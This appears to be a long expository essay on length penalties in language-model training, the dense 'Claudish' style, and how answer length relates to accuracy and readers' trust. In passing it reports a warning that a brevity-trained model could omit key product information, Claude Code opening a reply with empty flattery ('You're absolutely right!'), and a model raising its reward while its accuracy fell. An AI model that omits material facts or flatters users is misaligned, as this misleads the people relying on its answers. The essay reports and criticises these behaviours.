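In a separate study of 201 people writing documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. Conversations can evidently become both shorter and more useful. But the assistant saved words largely by asking what the user wanted before writing a long draft, rather than by developing a shorthand. The combined reward also makes it hard to tell how much the token penalty contributed.

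Even a very small penalty on the user's effort can affect training. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) defined the reward as task success minus 0.01 times the user's effort, measured by turns and visible text. If two conversations succeed with effort scores of 0.2 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.998 and 0.994. GRPO scales rewards within the group, so these become advantages of about 1 and −1, as large as if one conversation had succeeded and the other had failed. The penalty therefore decides between conversations when all succeed, but hardly matters when some fail. This is close to the rule that picks the shortest understood description, and the penalty's weight doesn't need to be chosen carefully.

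That study also trained the model to predict the user's reply to a draft and revise the draft before sending it. Under the same reward, this cut the number of user replies by 8 per cent on coding and 17 per cent on writing. The hidden drafts didn't count as effort because the user never read them, although an operator would still pay for their tokens. The users in training were again simulated, so the model learned from another model's replies rather than from people's.

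The main danger in open conversation is a poor definition of success. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to achieve its aim in as few words as possible could recommend a product and leave out important information. In a picture game, a description that omits too much leads to a wrong click, which the training counts as a failure. A shopper who buys the product may never learn what was left out, so the same training would count the shorter recommendation as a success.

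## Length penalties without a listener, and prose that is hard to read

In the picture games, researchers penalised extra words and also required a listener to understand the message. Developers who penalise tokens in ordinary training usually leave out the listener. They mainly want to shorten reasoning, and the reward depends on whether a program accepts the answer.

Reasoning is expensive because it produces so much text. In the energy measurements by Chung and colleagues, problem-solving outputs were nearly ten times as long as conversational ones. Users wait for this text, customers pay for it, and it fills the context window during long tasks. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that reasoning models often "overthink", which uses more compute without improving accuracy. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a setting for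 low, medium or high effort. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, links this setting to business customers' growing concern about their AI bills.

### What a length penalty does to accuracy

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token:

$$R(y) = c(y) - \lambda N(y),$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $N(y)$ and $\lambda$ are again its length and the price of a token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test of this reward on a model with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B, with $\lambda$ at 0.005. The table gives its results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average reward follows from the other two columns.

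| Training steps | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 53.9% | 0.147 |
| 30 | 48.2 | 41.6% | 0.175 |
| 50 | 29.4 | 35.6% | 0.209 |

The reward rose while the model got worse at mathematics. Saving 49 tokens added 0.245 to the reward, more than the 0.183 lost through lower accuracy. The length penalty also applies to wrong answers. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, the rewards differ only because of length, so training favours the shortest attempt.

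Penalising only correct answers avoids that problem, but *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) warns that simple penalties of this kind still often reduce performance. Newer methods vary the penalty. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one that penalises tokens more on problems the model usually solves and less on hard ones. *Stepwise Penalization* puts most of the penalty on reasoning steps that contribute little to the right answer. It reports 56.3 per cent less reasoning and 4.3 per cent higher accuracy.

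In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI describes a method that gives each problem a token budget based on the lengths of correct answers at the start of training. Training then alternates between a phase that enforces the budget and one that doesn't. When the budget is enforced, a correct answer that exceeds it earns no reward, but only on problems the model already solves often enough. Moonshot alternates the phases because models trained under rigid budgets kept cutting their reasoning short even when they had more tokens available.

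This method cut the output of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by 25 to 30 per cent with negligible loss of performance. Much of the text it removed was repeated checking and mechanical calculation. A version trained only on mathematics and programming also gave shorter outputs on science and general-knowledge tests.

Reasoning that is hard to follow matters little if nobody reads it. But if the habit spreads to the visible answer, models may save tokens there by making the answer harder to read.

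### Counting constructions that slow readers

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) suspect that this has happened. They open with a parody of recent AI prose, a sentence that is "quietly eating its own reader-patience budget". Their first study counts constructions that earlier experiments linked to slower or more effortful reading. The examples below come from models.

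| Construction | Example | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | The second word is hard to predict |
| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner … teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to remember the subject until the verb arrives |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The word order is less usual, and nothing marks the start of the clause |
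| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret a familiar noun |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | The subject and verb don't seem to match |

Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot, and five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. Twelve models each held ten casual conversations, with another model playing the user. The nine recent ones also fixed bugs in five software projects, and all 14 wrote essays on school assignments. In the coding sessions, they analysed only the final reply to each message, the part meant for the user.

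They compared this text with human writing: film subtitles for the conversations, a technical question-and-answer site for the coding sessions, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. They also had software translate every sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model had used it even though another wording was available.

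Compared with the translations, nearly all the recent models used more rare word pairs, more verbs made from nouns, more inanimate subjects of this kind and more relative clauses without "that". They used fewer relative clauses with "that", which suggests that they tend to skip the optional word. In conversation and coding, but not in essays, they also mostly used more stacked nouns and longer dependencies. All nine used more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects than people did.

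Translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so the round trip would make any distinctive prose more ordinary. The differences between models are therefore better evidence than the drop itself. The Llama models changed little. In the Olmo family, the effects grew from the base model to the assistant to the reasoning model. The reasoning model has only 7 billion parameters, but its effects were as large as those of the frontier models, which suggests that the source is post-training, not size. But the Olmo versions differ in several ways, so the trend can't show that a length penalty was responsible.

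The comparison with people is less secure. For rare word pairs and inanimate subjects, the only matching human texts Clark and colleagues scored were the school essays, written by students aged roughly 11 to 18, who probably use fewer rare word pairs than adults. The study also didn't time readers, so it infers the extra effort from earlier research on each construction.

### Clearer prose with fewer tokens

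Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, two months after Opus 5. It scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of the 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of these the 95 per cent intervals didn't overlap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) also describes the company's 5.5 models as clearer writers than the previous generation. Oberoi's *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (2026) quotes an early tester who called "verbose, hard-to-follow output" their biggest frustration with frontier models and credited Opus 5.5 with fixing it. Companies choose the testimonials they publish, so the 21 comparisons are stronger evidence.

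The clearer model also costs 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Its token prices fell by at least a fifth, so fewer tokens can account for only part of the saving. If the mix of work stayed the same, token use fell by at most a quarter. Oberoi reports a larger difference on one task, where a tester had Opus 5.5 audit and repair a 200,000-line program in under three hours. Opus 5 had taken over 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

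A model can therefore use fewer tokens for a task without writing prose that is harder to read. Avoiding a failed approach can save far more tokens than leaving out words like "that". The comparison shows that greater ability doesn't have to make prose dense, though it doesn't show which change in training made Opus 5.5 clearer.

### Training a model to drop "that"

In their second study, Clark and colleagues tested whether a length penalty can change a model's grammar. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. For a mailing event with "he", "the kids" and "a book", the model could generate "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". A program checked that every phrase was present and in the right role, and accepted either word order. The reward was one point for a correct sentence minus $\lambda$ per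 token.

The training used four kinds of sentence, each with two versions. In three kinds, one version was a token shorter. In the fourth, a control, both versions were the same length ("picked up the book" and "picked the book up"). The researchers tried four values of $\lambda$, from zero to 0.1, with and without a limit on drift from the starting model. They ran each combination three times.

They also derived what should happen when two correct versions differ by $\Delta$ tokens. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the shorter version by

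$$e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the limit on drift. With $\beta$ at 0.04 and a difference of one token, penalties of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 multiply the odds by about 1.3, 2.1 and 12. A model that began with no preference would then choose the shorter version 56, 68 or 92 per cent of the time. Without the limit, nothing offsets even the smallest penalty, so the shorter version keeps gaining for as long as training continues.

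With the limit, the model gradually used shorter versions more often as the penalty rose. Without the limit, it left out "that" over 98 per cent of the time in both constructions that allowed it, at every penalty above zero. With neither a penalty nor a limit, some runs ended up always using the shorter version and others never did, so training alone didn't produce a consistent preference for brevity.

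People include or omit "that" depending on context, as the theory of uniform information density predicts. In "He knew the answer was wrong", a reader may briefly take "He knew the answer" as complete, and adding "that" after "knew" prevents this. The program checking Qwen's sentences parsed both versions equally well, so including "that" only lowered the reward.

The preference partly spread to constructions not in the training. The model also became more likely to omit "that" after "sure" and "so". Of four less closely related choices, only one shifted. The model came to favour "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house", but only when there was no limit on drift. Its use of passives and "in order to" didn't change, and it had almost always written "all the cookies" instead of "all of the cookies" from the start.

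Clark and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The model has only 1.5 billion parameters, both studies cover only English, and the researchers couldn't observe the post-training of any frontier model. The experiment shows that a model can lose its sensitivity to context, but the shorter versions are still ordinary English, without stacked nouns or odd metaphors.

The two studies also don't connect directly, because developers use length penalties mainly to shorten reasoning, whereas the first study analysed replies to users. The closest link is Kimi K2.5, one of the nine recent models, which Moonshot says it trained with a budget reward. But Moonshot also used reward models that score helpfulness and whether the level of detail is appropriate, so K2.5's training did include a substitute for a reader.

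### Claudish

Programmers call this kind of prose "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng explains that the nickname refers to the compressed English of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and similar tools. Claudish packs complicated relationships into very short statements and uses technical expressions such as "gated on" (dependent on) and "load-bearing" (essential). Deng built a translator for it, which has had over a million views on X.

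An invented message in this style might be: "The retry guard is load-bearing: re-queue is auth-gated, so an expired-token run dies silently." In plain English, it could become:

> Please keep the check that runs before each retry. The program puts a failed job back in the queue only if the user is still logged in. Without the check, a job whose login has expired disappears, and nobody gets an error message.

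The original has 14 words and the rewrite 43. At the reading and typing speeds used earlier, the original saves about 7 seconds for a reader who understands it. It saves time on average only if fewer than about 26 per cent of readers have to ask what it means. This assumes people read both at the same speed per word, which favours the compressed original.

A length penalty can't explain all of this vocabulary, since "load-bearing" is no shorter than "essential". Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, cites one user's count of 0.5 uses of "load-bearing" per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 in Opus 4.7. This is only one person's count, but many users complained about the word at the time. Jadhav points out that a metaphor applied to everything no longer distinguishes anything. Some Claudish is therefore a verbal habit that makes text harder to understand without saving any tokens.

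### Why compression is not shared shorthand

"The angel" is also a compressed description, and a stranger might not understand it. But the tangram partners settled on that label together, while a reader of Claudish had no part in choosing its terms.

mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* quotes a Reddit user whose program contained a term "initialVerification". Claude began to write "IV" everywhere, which the user said could have meant "intravenous" or the Roman numeral four. It is a single anecdote, but it shows the difference clearly. "IV" is as short as any tangram label, yet the user had never agreed to it and eventually set up automatic rules to reject such terms.

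Many Claudish terms began as somebody's shorthand. Deng notes that they come from existing technical fields, and that Claude can combine precise vocabulary from more fields than any one person could. Each term is efficient among people who use it daily, but few readers work in all of those fields. In a long coding session, a label may also refer to notes and program output in the model's context window that the user has never read.

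Word counts can't distinguish shared shorthand from mere compression. Researchers could test for the difference by giving the same message to a user who took part in the conversation and to an equally skilled newcomer. If the message relies on shared shorthand, the user should understand it much better, but if the model has merely compressed it, both should struggle about equally.

Readers can learn the style. Deng says that people familiar with it can understand an agent's output immediately, and he has caught himself using words such as "byte-identical". Claudish may then become a common dialect among programmers. But readers have to do the learning themselves, whereas tangram partners worked out a label together.

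### How a text can be dense and too long

The length of an answer is the number of points it makes multiplied by the average number of words per point. Suppose a reader needs three points and each takes 20 words to explain clearly, for a total of 60 words. An answer that covers twelve points in 10 words each is 120 words long. It is twice as long as necessary, but each point gets only half the words it needs. The reader has to work out what all twelve points mean to find the three that matter.

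Users complain that AI prose can be both padded and too compressed. In *Asides on AI prose quality*, a discussion on the forum for the Julia programming language, one participant describes skimming over "fluff" from coding agents, then having to ask them to expand on the substance, which the agents had reduced to a single obscure word. The participant also complains that AI prose overemphasises details and underemphasises the central ideas. Jadhav gives examples of both padding and excessive compression. In one, a user answered "Yes please" to a question about deleting some code, and Claude Code began its reply with "You're absolutely right!", which added words but no information.

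The study by Clark and colleagues contains a small sign of the same thing. They ended a coding session early if the model's final replies reached a total of about 8,000 tokens, which happened in three of 45 sessions. All three were with Opus 5, whose prose was also denser than its successor's on nearly every measure.

Preference training can reward an answer for covering more points, as the research on length bias found. Clark and colleagues think the pressure to compress is more likely to come from verifiable-reward training. If a model keeps both habits, it will include too many points and explain each too briefly.

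A stricter token limit might make this worse. A judge may mark an answer down for leaving out a point, but will seldom do so for a missing "that" or a stacked noun. A model that has to save tokens therefore loses the fewest marks by keeping every point and compressing the wording, whereas an editor cutting the same text for a reader would start by removing nine of the twelve points.

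## Whether longer answers are more accurate or more useful to readers

The argument for longer answers is that the model or the reader often needs points that an editor might cut. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it has to spread a large calculation over several tokens. To multiply 3,847 by 692, it can write that 3,847 × 700 is 2,692,900 and that 3,847 × 8 is 30,776, then subtract. Each result it writes becomes input for the next step. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), a test of long reasoning, correct solutions generally got longer as tasks required more steps.

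Readers may need the extra words too. A beginner may need a definition that an expert would skip, and a chatbot seldom has information about which of them is asking. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analysed real conversations with chatbots and found that, among hard-to-read finance answers, the predicted rate of misunderstanding fell as the answers got longer.

These arguments apply to different text, because hidden reasoning can be long even when the visible answer is short. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) reports that reasoning made up most of the output of the two reasoning models it tested. Users often wait tens of seconds for the answer to begin, according to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026). An explanation after the answer can help the reader but can't make the answer more accurate.

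### Wordiness as a sign of uncertainty

People who don't know an answer often talk around it. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) found a similar pattern in language models and called it verbosity compensation. The paper defines this as a response that could be shorter without losing meaning, when the prompt asked for a concise one. It tested 14 models on questions whose correct answers had at most three tokens, and counted any response over three tokens as verbose.

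Some of the verbose responses were vague, such as "It is very large" when the answer was 3,029. Others listed several candidates. When asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model responded "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the answer was bunny costumes. The other types of verbose response repeated the question, added details or used needless formatting. GPT-4o was verbose 29 per cent of the time on average, and half the time on questions about whole books and film scripts.

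Zhang and colleagues scored each response by how much of the correct answer's wording it contained. This measure favours long responses because it doesn't penalise surplus words, yet verbose responses scored 12 percentage points lower than concise ones on average. Verbose responses scored higher in only 7 of the 70 combinations of model and question set.

Uncertainty also rose with length in all four models where the researchers measured it. They suggest that this starts with the first token. When a model is uncertain, it spreads probability more evenly across tokens instead of favoring one informative token, as it does when confident. The most likely token can then be a safe but uninformative one, such as a word from the question. A sentence that starts this way usually can't end after two or three words, so the answer is longer. This would happen whether or not training rewarded length.

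Wordiness can therefore be a warning sign. When researchers passed the verbose responses of a small model, Mistral 7B, to GPT-4o for a second attempt, only 16 per cent of the final answers were verbose.

### Why a correlation with length isn't enough

Hard questions can cause both wordiness and errors. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of easy questions and 40 per cent of hard ones right, however long its answers are. It gives long answers to 20 per cent of the easy questions and 60 per cent of the hard ones. With 100 questions of each kind, 42 of the 80 long answers are right (52.5 per cent), compared with 88 of the 120 short ones (about 73 per cent).

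| Answers | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 18 of 20 right | 24 of 60 right | 52.5% |
| Short | 72 of 80 right | 16 of 40 right | 73.3% |

The long answers look 21 points worse, although shortening them would change nothing. The largest average gap Zhang and colleagues found on any of their five question sets was similar, at 20 points.

Researchers can remove this problem by comparing several attempts at the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this for reasoning models and found that shorter attempts were still generally more accurate. But the errors may have caused the length. In *LongReasonArena*, failed attempts often moved from one wrong answer to another and returned to answers the model had already rejected. Stopping such an attempt early would save tokens without making it correct.

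In other cases, stopping early would help. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes reasoning models that reached the right answer, kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. To find out how often length itself does harm, researchers have to vary it and measure the effect on accuracy.

### Calculations nobody asked for

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, tested models on questions that need no calculation. They took school mathematics problems and replaced the final question with one asking for a number already in the text. One problem states that a large pizza has 16 slices and then asks how many slices a large pizza has. Llama 2 70B added up the slices in two large and two small pizzas and answered 48.

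ChatGPT did unnecessary calculations in 47 per cent of its answers. It was right 61 per cent of the time when it calculated and 97 per cent when it didn't. PaLM, an older Google model, was right about 41 per cent of the time either way. It often gave its answer before calculating, so the calculation couldn't affect the answer.

Chiang and Lee then told the models that they could leave out the step-by-step reasoning if the question was simple enough.

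| Model | Calculated, usual prompt | Calculated, allowed to skip | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, allowed to skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47.1% | 25.7% | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| Claude 2 | 74.7% | 40.7% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.3% | 54.4% | 54.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.3% | 45.8% | 39.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 88.6% | 32.7% | 41.4% | 68.3% |

Skipping steps didn't hurt any of these models, and the Llama models improved a great deal. However, the original correlation predicted the size of the gain poorly. If calculation had caused ChatGPT's whole gap in accuracy, calculating 21 percentage points less often should have raised its accuracy by about 8 points, but it rose by only 4. By the same reasoning, Claude 2 should have gained about 5 points but gained almost none, and Llama 2 70B should have gained 11 but gained 19. These models date from 2023, and the questions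 were unusually easy, so the results are weak evidence about problems that do need several steps.

### Brief answers from larger models

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, used ordinary benchmark questions and models from 2023 to 2025. From 1,485 problems, Hakim selected 115 on which small models had done better than large ones. Four larger and three smaller models answered these 115 with the usual prompt, with a request for a brief answer, and with a request for the answer alone.

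| Prompt | Larger models, accuracy | Smaller models, accuracy | Larger models, median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 40.2% | 84.4% | 197 |
| Brief answer | 66.5% | 81.3% | 78 |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 57 |

Hakim concludes that large models elaborate too much and introduce errors as they do so. But both groups did better when they gave a little explanation than when they gave none.

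The choice of problems probably inflates the gain. Hakim chose problems that large models had got wrong with the usual prompt, and the software always picked the most probable token, so repeating that prompt would largely reproduce the same mistakes. Almost any change of wording would have given the models another chance to answer correctly. Hakim didn't test a reworded prompt with no limit on length, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from brevity.

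For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt also asked for the letter of the chosen option, which the usual prompt didn't. The scoring software marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice, so some of the improvement may have come from a format that was easier to score.

The results for yes-or-no questions about a passage support this suspicion. The usual prompt for these questions already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt didn't shrink the gap between larger and smaller models. Hakim suggests that these questions require elaboration. But the brief prompt also asked for a reason, so it called for a longer answer than the usual one. The study shows that large models can do much better on some problems with a different prompt, but it is weaker evidence that length caused their errors.

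### When brevity causes errors

Demanding brevity can do harm when the question contains a false assumption. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models about stories from satirical websites and misleading forum posts. They asked, for example, which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. A model can accept the story in one word, "Italy", but it needs a sentence to explain that the story is satire.

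Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20 per cent. The researchers tested several wordings of both the brief and the neutral instructions, so the result can't be due to one phrase. Three language models judged the answers, and people reviewed a sample of those judgments.

A correct answer could still have been short, such as the five-word "None, the story is satire." The models may have treated the request for brevity as a request to answer without questioning the premise. Le Jeune and colleagues tested only models without a separate reasoning stage. A model that can first work out that a story is false may be able to reject it briefly.

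In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to be less verbose, limiting it to 25 words between tool calls, the points at which it opens a file or runs a program, according to LeadDev. Together with other changes to the prompt, the instruction reduced coding quality, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. Because of those other changes, it is impossible to tell how much harm the word limit did by itself. Text between tool calls is partly for the user, but it also stays in the context window, where the model can use it as notes.

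### More facts and more mistakes

A longer description needs more facts. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. The prompts for each person differed only in the requested length, which ranged from 100 to 500 words. Software split each biography into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results.

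The share of correct facts fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 90.5 at 500. In descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1 to 96.9. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the accuracy of the 400 extra words in a biography is

$$\frac{5\times 90.5 - 94.5}{4} = 89.5 \text{ per cent}.$$

The long biography contains nearly five times as many true facts as the short one and almost nine times as many false ones. It may suit someone who is collecting leads to check, but not someone who will copy the text into a report.

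To find out why accuracy fell, Zhao and colleagues also inserted a wrong birth date into the first sentence of each biography. The text that followed was about as accurate as it was without the error, so early mistakes weren't causing later ones. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. The researchers conclude that the model was running out of facts it could state reliably. In this case, asking for a longer answer did cause the extra errors, even though no single sentence was wordy.

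### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Readers often can't check an answer themselves, so they judge it partly by the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the explanation's length affects that judgement. In the experiments that varied length, 179 people estimated how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. The models had chosen each answer before they explained it, so a longer explanation couldn't make the answer more accurate.

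People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The version with no explanation had about 9 words and gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence.

People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read long explanations than when they read none. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person rated a random right answer higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, too small a difference to be evidence of an effect. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't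 convey. When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched those probabilities, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer, people's judgements improved.

Most participants weren't experts in the subjects, and an expert might well spot a mistake in a detailed explanation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of a chatbot's answers didn't predict how persuasive they were, although the personalised answers were only 21 words longer than the others.

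A medium length may make errors easier to catch. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers to critical-thinking questions, each with an explanation. The researchers had changed the conclusions of seven answers so that they no longer followed from the reasoning. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged one correctly.

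| Answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a planted error | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Correct | 72% | 81% | 80% |

A short explanation might give readers too little to check, and a long one might tire them. But each length group had only two or three answers with planted errors on average, and every answer was about a different question, so the medium group may have contained the easiest errors to spot.

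### What readers say they want

People's stated preferences don't always match how they read. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants were more likely to scan one chatbot's longer answers for relevant information than to read them through. When asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. Yet six participants preferred a version with shorter answers, and three preferred the longer ones. The two versions also differed in where they placed their questions to the user, so length may not explain the choice.

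Shorter text doesn't always save much reading time. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with shorter rewrites by language models, using predicted reading times rather than timings of real readers. The predicted time per word was higher for the rewrites, at 233 milliseconds compared with 230, and the predicted total fell only from 117.1 seconds to 115.6. People did respond faster to shorter descriptions in the picture games, but there training had also rewarded the speaker for being understood.

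### Seconds to prompt and minutes to read

Chatbot users usually read the text they ask for, and can ask for a shorter answer next time. That check is missing when people send generated text to somebody else. In *Generating words?*, a programmer calls it "an unforgivable asymmetry" when prose takes 30 seconds to prompt and 10 minutes to read, but has no objection to 15 seconds of prompting for 15 seconds of skimming.

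A text that takes 10 minutes to read would take a person about 46 minutes to type. If the sender instead generates it with a 30-second prompt, each reader spends 20 times as long on it as the sender did, and ten readers lose a total of an hour and 40 minutes. The sender has little reason to notice, because only the readers lose that time.

The effort of writing also gave readers some assurance that a text was worth their time. Oxide, a computer company, says in its guidance on using language models that readers used to presume the writer had put more thought into a text than reading it would require, and that generated prose undermines this presumption. One programmer reports skimming long posts after two paragraphs unless they come from a trusted author. People who write long texts without a language model may therefore lose readers too.

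The programmer suggests sending three to five paragraphs and a code example, or perhaps just the prompt. The prompt contains everything the sender contributed, so a longer version helps only if the model adds something the recipient needs and couldn't easily generate.

### When extra words help

The length of a model's reasoning affects its accuracy mainly on problems of medium difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) grouped questions by how well a model could solve them and found that length hardly mattered for those it usually got right or usually got wrong. On the other questions, accuracy was highest when an attempt was about as long as the model's average correct one, or slightly shorter, and it fell when attempts were much shorter or longer. A fixed word limit therefore makes little sense for reasoning, because it saves tokens on easy problems but cuts off useful work on those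 of medium difficulty.

For readers, the kind of material added matters more than the amount. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examines how students who were confused responded to an AI tutor. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after accounting for length. Each additional 100 words was associated with about 20 per cent lower odds of understanding, which would reduce a 60 per cent chance to about 55 per cent. The researchers didn't vary length experimentally, and students with harder problems may have received longer replies.

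*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compares brief explanations by experts, which focused on the rule people had to learn, with wordier ones by language models. The experts' explanations helped learners who had started out well. People given the models' explanations did no better than people who learned by themselves, although machine judges rated those explanations highly. These results are exploratory and apply to subgroups, but they suggest that people can learn more from a well-chosen rule than from a thorough explanation of it.

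A longer visible answer is most likely to be worth reading when a short one would leave a false assumption uncorrected, or when the reader lacks the background to use the short one. Extra words are a poor way to show that an answer is right, since they can make readers more confident without helping them spot mistakes. A source or a calculation that readers can check would be a better use of the space.
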